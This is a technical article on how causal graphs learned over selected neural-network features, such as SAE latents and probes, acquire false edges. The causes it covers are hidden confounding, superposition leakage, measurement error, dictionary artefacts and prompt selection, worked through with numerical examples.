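# Hidden confounding in causal graphs learned over a subset of neural network features

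## Feature graphs and the assumption of causal sufficiency

A feature graph is a diagram of part of a neural network's computation. Its nodes are features, which are quantities the network computes between input and output, such as how strongly a passage reads as French. Its arrows represent the influence of one feature on another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute what they do, draw these graphs because the full network has too many parts to follow. One way to obtain the arrows is to run many inputs through the network, record the values of the chosen features, and apply a causal discovery algorithm, which infers cause and effect from patterns of statistical dependence in those values.

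Most causal discovery algorithms assume causal sufficiency, meaning that every common cause of two measured variables is also measured. A researcher who picks sixty features out of many thousands has little reason to expect this assumption to hold. If an unmeasured feature affects two measured ones, those two can be correlated, and the algorithm may draw an arrow between them even though neither affects the other.

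### Features and how researchers read them

At each layer a network holds an activation vector $h$, a list of $d$ numbers (1,024 of them in GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from OpenAI). A feature is a quantity computed inside the network that a researcher treats as one variable, usually the activation along one direction in this $d$-dimensional space. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives the usual picture as a sum,

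$$h = \sum_i \alpha_i f_i + b,$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $\alpha_i$ is its strength on the present input and $b$ is a constant offset. The claim that concepts correspond to directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form it covers all concepts and in its weak form only some. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites evidence for the weak form, and regards the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

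The easiest variable to read is a single neuron, one coordinate of $h$, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a neuron often makes a poor variable. A probe is a small supervised model that reads a named concept from activations. For example, a researcher labels some texts as French and others as not, then fits a classifier to their activation vectors. A probe finds only concepts that someone thought to label. It also detects what a layer encodes whether or not later layers use it, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out in its survey of false findings in the field.

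A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, small network that rewrites $h$ as a longer vector $z$ with few non-zero entries and then rebuilds $h$ from it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and training penalises reconstruction error and lack of sparsity in $z$. Each entry of $z$ is called an SAE latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. An SAE latent is measured, unlike the latent variables in statistics, which are unobserved. The part of $h$ that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, called the SAE error term, may also carry features.

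Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a layer with two neurons might represent one feature along the horizontal axis, a second along the vertical axis, and a third between them, along $(0.6, 0.8)$. An input that contains only the third feature, at strength 1, then produces the activation vector $(0.6, 0.8)$. Projecting this vector onto the first feature's direction gives 0.6, and projecting it onto the second's gives 0.8, although neither feature is present. Such interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

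### The network as a structural causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables together with a function for each one that computes it from others. In the notation of Camps-Valls, Gerhardus and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data*, each variable follows a rule

$$V_i := f_i(pa_i, \varepsilon_i),$$

where $pa_i$ are its causal parents and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise that stands for everything the model leaves out. An arrow from every parent to its child gives the causal graph. If no route along the arrows leads back to its start, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

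A feedforward network fits this scheme directly. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe the compute graph as the causal graph. The input comes from outside the model, and earlier activations determine every later one. Arrows run from earlier layers to later ones, and in an ordinary language model they never run from a later word to an earlier one.

The network itself has no noise. Asiaee (2026) emphasises in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that every activation is deterministic for a fixed input, and that chance enters only when the researcher samples inputs. A 50% chance that the French feature is active means that half the texts in the sample activate it. Dependence between two features is therefore a property of the network and the dataset together, and changing the dataset can change it even if the weights stay the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*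 accordingly defines the causal model as a pair, the network and a distribution over inputs.

The standard model also requires the noise terms to be independent of one another, and this matters more for graph learning. Camps-Valls and colleagues explain that if two noise terms were dependent, something must connect them, and the modeller should add it as a variable. In a graph over a few dozen features, the part of each feature that its measured parents don't explain is still a function of the input. These unexplained parts are independent only if the omitted features and the regularities of the dataset happen to leave no link between them.

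An intervention sets or changes a feature during a forward pass, then lets the rest of the network run. It is written do(X), or do(X = x) for a particular value. The basic form replaces the function that computes X with a constant, which deletes every arrow into X and leaves the other functions unchanged. Asiaee's examples include setting a neuron to zero and patching, which copies in the activation's value from a different input.

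### From independence to arrows

Two features are independent if knowing the value of one gives no information about the other across the sampled inputs. They are conditionally independent given a third if this holds among inputs on which the third has the same value. D-separation is the rule that connects these facts to a DAG, and three-node patterns are enough to explain it.

In a chain, A → B → C, an early feature for "mentions a court" (A) affects a feature for legal register (B), which affects a feature that predicts legal vocabulary (C). A and C are correlated across texts, but not among texts with the same degree of legal register.

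In a fork, A ← B → C, one feature drives two others. Suppose B marks French text, A marks grammatical gender and C marks French quotation marks. Half the texts are French, and A and C are each active on 80% of the French texts and 20% of the rest, independently within each group. Each is then active on half of all texts. If A and C were independent overall, they would be active together on 25% of texts, but they are active together on 34% (half of 64% plus half of 4%). Among the French texts, they are active together on 64%, which is 0.8 times 0.8, so they are independent there. Observing A also differs from intervening on it. C is active on 68% of the texts where A is active, but if an experimenter forces A on in every text, C stays active on 50%, because A has no effect on C.

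In a collider, A → B ← C, conditioning on B has the opposite effect and creates a dependence between A and C. Suppose a legal topic and a polite user each activate a feature for formal wording, and the topic is unrelated to politeness in the dataset. Among prompts where the formal feature is active, those without a legal topic are more likely to come from a polite user than those with one.

Longer paths follow the same rules. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) defines two features as d-separated by a set of nodes Z if Z blocks every path between them. Z blocks a path if it contains the middle node of a chain or fork on that path, or if the path has a collider and Z contains neither the collider nor any of its descendants. Under the causal Markov condition, d-separated variables are conditionally independent in the data.

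A learning algorithm infers the graph from independences in the data, so it needs faithfulness, the assumption that every such independence reflects the structure of the graph. In the textbook case, faithfulness fails because one feature raises another along one path and lowers it by the same amount along a second, so the two look unrelated. Camps-Valls and colleagues note that exact cancellation almost never happens in linear models, but they call faithfulness a strong assumption because near-cancellation is common and a test on finite data cannot distinguish it from exact cancellation. There are some specific reasons to worry about cancellation in trained networks. McGrath and colleagues found that late layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model tend to suppress the word the model favours most, and that when they knocked out one attention layer, a later one often partly compensated.

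Deterministic relationships between features can also hide causal links, though this problem is less familiar. Suppose a layer-10 feature copies a layer-5 feature and drives a layer-15 feature. Among inputs with the same layer-5 value, the copy is constant and therefore independent of the layer-15 feature. A graph learned from conditional independence tests can then omit the direct arrow from the copy to the layer-15 feature, even though the network has that connection.

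Even if we assume faithfulness, a chain (A → B → C) and a fork (A ← B → C) imply the same independence, between A and C given B, so independence tests cannot distinguish them. The order of the network's layers helps here by adding a constraint that most sciences lack, since a feature in a later layer cannot cause one in an earlier layer.

Suppose two features, X and Y, are dependent and no other feature is measured. Under causal sufficiency, either X causes Y or Y causes X, and layer order may settle which. Without sufficiency, an unmeasured L could instead cause both, with neither acting on the other (X ← L → Y). A DAG over X and Y alone cannot represent this case. Other graphs represent it with additional marks, such as a bidirected edge, X ↔ Y.

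### What "hidden" means when everything is readable

In most sciences, a common cause is hidden because nobody measured it, and often because nobody could. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) concludes that real data inevitably violate causal sufficiency, since we cannot always observe every variable. This reason does not apply to a neural network, whose owner can read every activation on every input and knows the full computation graph. Once the input is included as a node, no common cause is missing from that graph.

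The full causal graph of a network is too large and dense to be a useful explanation. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers of 1,024 dimensions, so for a prompt of twenty tokens its main pathway alone holds almost half a million densely connected numbers. Experiments on single neurons do little to simplify the graph. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, observes that intervening on one neuron reveals a link to all the neurons downstream, which merely reproduces the architecture. At the other extreme, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any network counts as a causal model with one variable, its output as a function of its input. A useful graph lies between these extremes, so researchers have to choose which variables it includes.

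That choice hides causes. The researcher leaves some out, as when an analysis keeps only the most active SAE latents. Others never became variables because no probe was trained for them and the SAE has no separate latent for them. Both kinds are omitted features. An omitted feature does little harm if it only mediates between two measured features, since the arrow from the first to the second still correctly represents indirect influence. It becomes a hidden confounder when it influences two or more measured features, directly or through other omitted features.

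### Learning edges and tracing them

Researchers find the arrows of a feature graph in two different ways. One is tracing, which starts from the network's own wiring and tests which connections matter for some behaviour. Bleher describes the best-known tracing methods: ACDC removes edges one at a time by patching and keeps those whose removal damages the behaviour, while EAP (edge attribution patching) estimates the same effects from gradients. A hidden confounder is much less likely to distort the result of an actual intervention, because setting X cuts it off from its causes, including any omitted from the graph. If Y does not change when X is set, something else made them vary together. However, Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that tracing misses causes when several are each sufficient for the same effect, and that A can affect B and B can affect C without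 A affecting C.

The other approach learns edges from how features co-vary. Hidden confounding is most severe here because the algorithm has no other evidence. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, motivate causal discovery by the fact that experiments are difficult or impossible in many sciences. Experiments on a neural network are routine, and the reason to avoid them is the amount of computation they require. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of SAE dictionaries makes intervention-based methods impractical, and uses sparse regression instead.

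*Beyond the Black Box* (2025) learns a graph from how features co-vary in a generative image model. It trains sparse autoencoders at several noise levels, records which latents are among the most active for each image, and runs the PC algorithm on the resulting table of zeros and ones. PC removes the edge between two variables when it finds them independent given some set of the others, and it assumes causal sufficiency.

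In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) trained autoencoders with 256 SAE latents on layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, averaging activations over each prompt, and kept the 64 latents that were most often active. They then fitted a linear model with a penalty that forces the graph to be a DAG. Three sets of reasoning questions, with 300 examples each, gave three graphs of 226 to 260 arrows. Activations in one layer do not affect one another during a forward pass; they are all computed from the layers below, so none of the arrows can represent one SAE latent acting on another within the pass. Any common causes of the 64 latents lie in the lower layers and the prompt, where the graph has no nodes, so causal sufficiency fails by construction. Meherab and colleagues list the single layer among their limitations, but they give it as a reason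 to build graphs over several layers and do not mention hidden causes there.

Causal discovery does not require causal sufficiency. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) used a method that allows for hidden causes to study how interpretable features of images relate to a classifier's output, and assumed in advance only that the output does not cause the features. Where the data could not rule out confounding, the paper advises drawing only a negative conclusion, such as that the chosen features were not rich enough to identify what causes the output.

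## How omitted and superposed features produce false edges

A small example shows how many false arrows a single omitted feature can produce, and where they appear.

### Four measured features and one omitted

A network computes three features in an early layer: A, D and U. They are independent across inputs, and each has variance 1. A middle-layer feature B adds up A and U, and a later feature C adds up U and D:

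$$B = A + U + \varepsilon_B, \qquad C = U + D + \varepsilon_C.$$

The noise terms also have variance 1 and are independent of everything else. They stand for whatever else in the network contributes to B and C. For example, U might mark French text, A might mark a formal tone, and D might mark a quotation. B would then promote the polite pronoun "vous", and C would promote French quotation marks. The researcher records A, B, C and D on many inputs, but not U.

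B and C each have variance 3 and share only U, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1/3. Neither causes the other, so forcing B up would not change C. But an algorithm that assumes causal sufficiency must put an edge between them. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) shows the simplest case of this error, in which the algorithm leaves the false edge undirected. In a neural network, the researcher would usually use the order of the layers to direct the edge from B to C. The layer order is correct, but the resulting graph falsely states that B causes C.

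A second false arrow is less obvious. A and C have no common cause and no correlation. However, B is a collider between A and U, so conditioning on B makes A and U dependent. Among texts with the same value of B, the more formal ones tend to be less French, since either property can account for the same B, and less French texts have a lower C. The partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after removing what B linearly predicts of each variable, is

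$$\rho_{AC\cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{AC} - \rho_{AB}\,\rho_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AB}^2)(1-\rho_{BC}^2)}} = \frac{0 - 0.577 \times 0.333}{\sqrt{0.667 \times 0.889}} = -0.25.$$

Once the features are ordered, many DAG learners in effect regress each feature on those before it and draw an arrow for every nonzero coefficient. C comes last here, so the learner regresses it on A, B and D. D gets its true coefficient of 1. The regression also uses A and B to estimate U. B − A equals U plus noise of the same variance, so the best linear estimate of U is half of B − A. A therefore gets a coefficient of −0.5 and B gets 0.5.

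| Arrow | Effect in the network | Coefficient in the learned DAG |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | 1 | 1 |
| D → C | 1 | 1 |
| B → C | 0 | 0.5 |
| A → C | 0 | −0.5 |

Half of the arrows are false. More data won't remove them, because the coefficients correctly describe how the four features vary together. The DAG reproduces every variance and correlation among them exactly, so it would also fit new inputs well. Placing C before B doesn't help either, because the learner then draws false arrows from C and D into B.

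The learned graph also suggests a mechanism that doesn't exist. According to its coefficients, a formal tone (A) suppresses French quotation marks (C) directly (−0.5) and promotes them by the same amount through "vous" (B) (1 × 0.5). Faithfulness rules out such exact cancellation, so an algorithm that relies on it makes a different mistake. PC tests A and C without conditioning on anything, finds them independent and removes the edge between them. The only false edge left is the one between B and C. PC's orientation rules put an arrowhead at each end of that edge, which no DAG allows. FCI represents such an edge as B ↔ C.

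The correlation between B and C is weaker when U influences them less. If U enters both with coefficient $u$ instead of 1, their correlation is $u^2/(2+u^2)$, which is 0.11 for $u = 0.5$. The standard error of a correlation near zero is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent inputs, or 0.06 for 300 inputs and 0.01 for 10,000. Meherab and colleagues used 300 examples per graph, which is enough to detect the correlations in the original example easily, but the 0.11 correlation only some of the time. One omitted feature can also influence many measured ones, and then every pair of them may get a false edge.

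### Leakage through overlapping directions

In this example, U influences both B and C. Superposition can produce a false edge even when no feature influences both of the measured ones. This happens because the researcher observes only a reading of each feature, such as a projection, a probe's output or the value of an SAE latent, and readings pick up interference from overlapping directions.

Take two independent features P and Q, each with variance 1, and an omitted feature U that is independent of both and also has variance 1. If each reading picks up 0.3 of U, then

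$$R_P = P + 0.3\,U, \qquad R_Q = Q + 0.3\,U.$$

The readings have variance 1.09 and covariance 0.09, so their correlation is about 0.08. With 10,000 independent samples, this is eight standard errors from zero, and any reasonable test will detect a dependence. At that sample size, a leakage of 0.14 into each reading is enough to reach the usual 5% significance threshold.

The edge between $R_P$ and $R_Q$ is false as a claim about P and Q, although it correctly describes the readings, which have U as a common cause. Changing P in the network would not change Q. If a researcher measured P and Q along directions free of U, the correlation would disappear without any change to the network. In the example with B and C, however, measuring the four features better would make no difference, because U contributes to the features themselves.

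Two random directions in the 1,024 dimensions of GPT-2 Medium typically overlap by about 0.03. If each reading picked up only 0.03 of U, the two readings would correlate at about 0.001, which is too small for 10,000 samples to detect. Random packing therefore makes any one omitted feature fairly harmless, although thousands of them may add up. Overlap between two measured features has a larger effect. If $R_P$ contains 0.03 of Q and $R_Q$ contains 0.03 of P, the readings correlate at about 0.06, because a leak into one reading is enough to correlate them, whereas U has to leak into both. A trained probe can adjust its direction to avoid an interfering feature, but no direction avoids all the others when a layer holds more features than dimensions.

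The overlaps also don't appear to be random. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders to compress lists of which words occur in a passage of text. They used the 10,000 most frequent words after removing common function words, so the true features were known. In such a model, the reconstruction of feature $i$ is

$$\hat f_i = \sigma\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j + b_i\Big),$$

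where $w_i$ is the feature's direction and the sum collects leakage from every feature that overlaps with it. The earlier view of superposition treats this sum as noise, which the model keeps small by spreading directions apart and removes with a nonlinearity. Prieto and colleagues found that the model can instead make use of it. Words that often occur together received overlapping directions, so that "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". Related words clustered most clearly when the model had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights.

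This arrangement helps compression but makes graph learning harder. If "December" is omitted, the readings for "Christmas" and other words that accompany it can all include some of its activation, with the same sign. The readings then correlate more strongly than the words do. The nonlinearity can set a reading to zero when it contains only leakage, but leakage still adds to any reading whose own feature is active.

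Other work also finds that features overlap systematically. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which concepts share directions because they are related. In its example, features for a hand game interfere with one another, as do features for a coin, but there is no interference between the two groups. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) argues that related features overlap in meaningful ways, and that researchers have been too quick to blame random packing for the side effects of editing a feature. A false edge between related features is especially hard to notice because it looks plausible.

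Reading connections directly from the weights doesn't avoid the problem. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) describes a one-layer model in which the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This is probably because many connections share too few dimensions. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats. Unlike the edge between $R_P$ and $R_Q$, a connection like the one from "IN" to "utions" exists in the weights, but it serves no purpose and may almost never affect a prediction.

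### Noisy readings

Leakage is one kind of measurement error. A neural network has no instrument noise, so measurement error here means any difference between a reading and the feature's actual value. Other kinds include a probe's mistakes and the detail lost by averaging over a prompt. Error matters most when the algorithm conditions on the reading, because conditioning on an inaccurate reading removes only part of the dependence that the feature explains.

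In a chain X → Z → Y, let X have variance 1, Z equal X plus noise, and Y equal Z plus noise, with both noises of variance 1. X and Y have a correlation of 0.58 but are independent given Z. If the researcher measures Z with additional noise of variance 1, X and Y have a partial correlation of 0.32 given the measurement. The algorithm therefore keeps a direct edge between X and Y, although X affects Y only through Z. All three features have nodes in the graph, but the true Z is still an unmeasured variable, because its node contains only the noisy measurement.

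If the measurement noise has variance $m$, the partial correlation is

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{(1+m)(2+3m)}}.$$

With $m = 0.03$, the error makes up about 1.5% of the reading's variance, and the partial correlation is 0.02. A test on 10,000 independent inputs will detect a dependence of that size about half the time. Larger samples make false edges of this kind more likely to pass the test, and activations are easy to collect, so an error this small can matter here even though a researcher might safely ignore it in a field with few observations.

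Turning activations into zeros and ones has a similar effect. If the researcher records only whether Z is above or below its average, X and Y still correlate at 0.33 within each half, about as much as with the noisy reading. *Beyond the Black Box* ran PC on binary activations. In that data, conditioning on a feature whose strength matters may therefore fail to make its causes and effects independent, even if the SAE latent tracks the feature perfectly.

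The literature on causal discovery treats this as a problem of graph structure. *Independence Testing-Based Approach to Causal Discovery under Measurement Error* (2022) draws an arrow from each true variable to its measured value, and notes that d-separations among the true variables usually don't hold among the measured values. Blom, Klimovskaia and colleagues (2018) explain why in *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery*. A noisy reading has no effects of its own in the graph, so it doesn't lie on the path between X and Y and cannot block it. They prove that if two variables are dependent but become independent given a reading with random error, that independence must violate faithfulness.

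Blom and colleagues also show that measurement error can reverse an arrow. They simulated a chain of three variables in which only the middle one was measured with noise. Once error made up more than about 30% of that measurement's variance, the first variable and the middle measurement tested as independent given the last, using 100 samples. The last variable was a good enough proxy for the true middle one that the algorithm placed it in the middle of the chain. With slightly less error, the test results matched no causal graph that satisfies the standard assumptions. In a neural network, layer order would prevent the reversal if the features come from different layers, but it would not remove the extra edge.

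One badly read feature can produce several false edges. If Z mediates between three earlier features and three later ones, a noisy reading of Z may leave up to nine false edges from the first group to the second. *Improving Bayesian Network Structure Learning in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2020) uses this pattern in an algorithm that looks for several suspicious edges connected with the same variable, attributes them to error in that variable, and deletes those whose removal improves the graph's score.

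*Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2017) notes that if the error variance is known, one can correct for it more directly by recovering the covariances of the true variables and applying an ordinary algorithm such as PC. In the chain above, the reading of Z has variance 3, and subtracting the error variance of 1 brings the partial correlation between X and Y to exactly zero. The error variance is usually unknown, so Blom and colleagues derive an upper bound for it from groups of four measured variables that share a single separating cause. Their tests can then return "unknown" when the possible error is large enough to change the answer.

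These corrections assume that each reading's error is independent of the other errors and of the features, which is doubtful for a neural network. In the superposition example, $R_P$ and $R_Q$ have the same error, 0.3U. Subtracting the error variance from each reading's variance leaves their covariance at 0.09, so the false edge remains.

### What sparse autoencoder training adds

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to separate overlapping features, but the pressure to reconstruct activations with few active latents can make the autoencoders' readings differ systematically from the features.

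The best-known distortion is feature absorption, in which a specific SAE latent takes over part of a general one's role. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that track the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One latent activated on words starting with S but not on "short", which activated a latent specific to that word instead. The direction of the "short" latent contained some of the "starts with S" direction, so that latent alone could represent both the word and its first letter. Every SAE they tested on a language model showed absorption, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs.

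Absorption can change the sign of a dependence. In one simulation, a general feature (such as "starts with S") is active on 25% of inputs, and a specific feature (such as the word "short") is active on 5%, always together with the general one. The two features correlate at 0.40. After complete absorption, the general SAE latent is active only on the 20% of inputs where the specific feature is absent, and the two SAE latents correlate at −0.11. A graph learned from these latents would show "short" suppressing "starts with S".

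Absorption also adds edges to later features. Suppose a later feature depends only on whether a word starts with S. The general "starts with S" latent misses "short", so the later feature remains statistically dependent on the "short" latent after the algorithm conditions on the general one, and the algorithm draws an arrow from "short" to the later feature. The "short" latent does carry information about the letter S, so this arrow is correct for the latent but false for the concept in its label. Chanin and colleagues found that removing the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but that the effect disappeared if they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction. An intervention on the SAE latent could therefore confirm the arrow without revealing that the label is wrong.

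Feature hedging affects dictionaries that are too narrow. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that when two features are correlated and only one has an SAE latent, that latent absorbs some of the other feature because this improves reconstruction. They trained a single-latent SAE on two artificial features, the second of which appeared only with the first. The latent's direction had a component of the second feature about a quarter as large as its component of the first. When the features were negatively correlated, the second feature's component was negative.

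Hedging in Gemma 2 2B was measured by adding 64 SAE latents to trained dictionaries, continuing training, and checking how far the old directions shifted along the new ones. In one case, adding an SAE latent for style sheets in web pages mainly changed an older one for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link style sheets. Hedging fell sharply as dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 SAE latents, but no dictionary was free of it. Absorption rises with width, so choosing a different width doesn't remove both problems.

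Hedging is a problem for causal graphs because it mixes features that have no SAE latent of their own into the latents for other features. The researcher cannot add such a feature to the graph, and if it is correlated with several measured features, it can distort the measurements of all of them.

An SAE can also mix features when it allows too few active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built a set of five artificial features, each active 40% of the time, so that two were active on average. One feature was correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. An SAE limited to an average of two active latents recovered all five features, but one limited to 1.8 mixed the correlated feature into the latents for the other four. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active latents, though for real language models their evidence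 is an indirect measure, because nobody knows the true features.

Leakage from a correlated feature is more damaging than the independent leakage considered earlier. Suppose two uncorrelated features each correlate at 0.4 with a third, all three have variance 1, and the reading of each of the first two picks up 0.1 of the third. The two readings then correlate at about 0.08, the same correlation that a leakage of 0.3 from an independent U produced. Measuring the third feature perfectly and conditioning on it removes the leaked part but not the false edge, because the two features, and therefore their readings, have a partial correlation of −0.19 given the third.

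TopK SAEs add a further distortion because they keep only the $k$ largest latent values on each input and set the rest to zero, so one latent's activation can force another to zero. If $n$ latents are statistically interchangeable and exactly $k$ of them are active, the on-off states of any two correlate at $-1/(n-1)$, which is −0.11 for ten latents and about −0.00006 for 16,000. The effect is therefore negligible for a typical pair in a large dictionary, though it may be noticeable within a small group of latents that regularly compete for the last of the $k$ places.

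The same rule can also create a larger, positive dependence. The value an SAE latent must exceed to stay active depends on everything else in the input, so this cut-off is a common cause of all the readings. Imagine two independent weak features, each present on half of the inputs. On half of the inputs, chosen independently of both features, strong omitted features take all $k$ places. Each weak feature's latent is then active on 25% of inputs, and the two are active together on 12.5%, twice what independence would predict. The latents' correlation is 1/3, although the features are independent.

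Other designs, such as BatchTopK, avoid this. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) explains that BatchTopK spreads the budget of active SAE latents over a whole batch of inputs during training, then estimates a fixed threshold for later use. With a fixed threshold, an SAE latent no longer loses its place because others are active. The readings may still suffer from absorption and hedging, and Lamsiyah and colleagues caution against treating an inactive SAE latent as evidence that the information is absent.

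An SAE latent may track a concept accurately and still have no influence on the output. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on artificial languages, including one of arithmetic expressions. They found a latent that was active exactly when one more expression was needed to complete a sequence. In the cases they report, fixing this latent at a high, zero or negative value did not change how many expressions the model produced. The model presumably gets the count from another source, which is a hidden common cause of the latent and the output. A graph learned from their correlation could easily include a false edge between them.

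### Dependence that comes from the prompts

The choice of prompts can create false edges even when every reading is accurate. Researchers often pool several tasks to get more data or more variation. If two features have different averages in different tasks, task identity becomes a common cause of both. For example, take two tasks of equal size in which the features are independent within each task and have variance 1. If each feature's average is one unit higher in the second task, the features have a correlation of 0.2 in the pooled data.

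Pooling can also hide an edge. If the two features have a correlation of −0.25 within each task, the difference between tasks cancels this correlation exactly, so the pooled features are uncorrelated. The algorithm then deletes an edge that the data from either task would support.

The simplest remedy is to learn a separate graph for each task. Meherab and colleagues did this for their three sets of reasoning questions, though each set may mix several kinds of question. Another option is to add task identity to the graph as a variable that can influence the features but not be influenced by them. This works only for differences the researcher has labelled, and a prompt's topic, language and template can have the same effect as the task.

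Filtering prompts by whether the model answers correctly can also create a correlation between independent features. Researchers often filter this way when they want to explain how a model solves a task. Correctness depends on the model's features, so keeping only correct answers conditions on a common effect. Suppose that one feature marks a fact the model recalls and another marks a hint in the prompt. Each is present on half of the prompts, independently of the other, and the model answers correctly if at least one is present. Among the correct answers, every prompt without the hint must be one where the model recalls the fact, and the two features have a correlation of −0.5. If the model instead answers correctly on 90% of prompts with at least one feature and 30% of prompts with neither, the correlation is −0.25.

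Keeping only the prompts that the model answers correctly introduces selection bias, and Blom and colleagues list the absence of such bias among the standard assumptions of causal discovery. Adding correctness to the graph as a variable doesn't remove the bias, because correctness has the same value for every remaining prompt. Filtering can also remove real structure. If a correct answer required both the fact and the hint, both features would be present on every remaining prompt, and without variation in either, the algorithm could not connect them to anything. The remedy is to learn the graph from all the prompts, including those that the model answers wrongly.

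## Choosing the features and measuring what they leave out

Before collecting data, a researcher must decide which layers and token positions to read, whether to read them with probes or SAE latents, how wide a dictionary to use, and how many features to keep. Each decision omits something that could be a hidden confounder. The researcher can measure part of what is missing and keep that part in the graph as an extra node.

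### Layers

As in the single-layer graphs of Meherab and colleagues, two features X and Y in layer 12 cannot affect each other within a forward pass, because the network computes both from the layers below. This holds even across token positions, because attention, the operation that moves information between positions, reads from the layer below. If X and Y are dependent and the researcher did not filter the prompts, they must have a common cause in a lower layer or in the prompts. So every true edge between features in the same layer is bidirected, X ↔ Y.

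If editing the layer-12 activation along X's direction changes the reading of Y in the same activation, the two directions overlap. The change doesn't show that X affects Y, because the network computes nothing between the edit and the reading.

A graph with only bidirected edges is unusually easy to learn. Every middle node on a path is a collider, like Z in X ↔ Z ↔ Y, because both edges have an arrowhead at it. Conditioning can therefore create a dependence but never remove one. Assuming faithfulness, two features share an edge exactly when they are dependent, so a pairwise test is enough to decide. For the 64 SAE latents of Meherab and colleagues, the correct graph would only mark which of the 2,016 pairs are dependent.

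A feature can affect only features in later layers. Suppose a researcher reads 60 features, ten from each of six layers. Of the 1,770 pairs, 270 are within a layer and can have only bidirected edges. For the other 1,500, layer order rules out one causal direction but not a hidden confounder, which may lie in a layer the researcher skipped.

A "layer" here means a point where the researcher reads activations. Each block of a language model usually has an attention part followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), so a feature in the attention output can affect one in the MLP output of the same block, except in models that compute the two parts in parallel. Both parts add their outputs to the residual stream, a running total that carries information to all later layers. A layer-3 feature can affect a layer-20 feature directly through this stream, so a large distance between layers doesn't rule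 out an arrow between their features.

### Copies and averages

A feature also stays readable in the residual stream long after the layer that computed it. In a LessWrong post, David Udell describes SAE latents in GPT-2 Small that keep the same meaning from layer to layer. On the prompt "Copyright (C", one chain of these latents tracked the open parenthesis, and others tracked possible completions of the letter C.

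Copying can reverse an arrow even when the researcher applies layer order correctly. Suppose a feature for French text first appears in layer 5, drives a feature for polite pronouns in layer 7, and is still readable in layer 10. A researcher who reads the French feature only in layer 10 will find it correlated with the pronoun feature and, following layer order, will draw the arrow from the pronoun feature to the French one. The correct edge between these two readings is bidirected, because both depend on the layer-5 feature. To avoid this, the researcher can read each feature in the earliest layer where a probe or SAE latent recovers it.

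A copy can also break the pairwise rule for features in one layer. If a layer-11 feature drives both X and Y in layer 12, and Z in layer 12 is an exact copy of that feature, then X and Y are independent given Z, although Z affects neither. PC would remove the edge between X and Y and place Z between them. That graph is wrong for layer 12, although it reflects a real common cause in layer 11.

A different kind of dictionary, the cross-layer transcoder, can shorten chains of copies. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single activation vector. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder to graph the computation of Anthropic's models on single prompts. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For the prompt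 "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in layer 1. Merging also reduces the risk that one missing copy breaks the path. However, the ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforced each other through later layers. If the model itself works this way, the merged graph omits that interaction.

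Researchers must also choose which token positions to measure. Reading only the last token of each prompt omits what the network computed at earlier positions, and attention may carry a common cause from those positions into several of the measured features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) keep positions separate when all prompts follow a template that gives each position the same role in every prompt. For other text, they add up a feature's effects over all positions.

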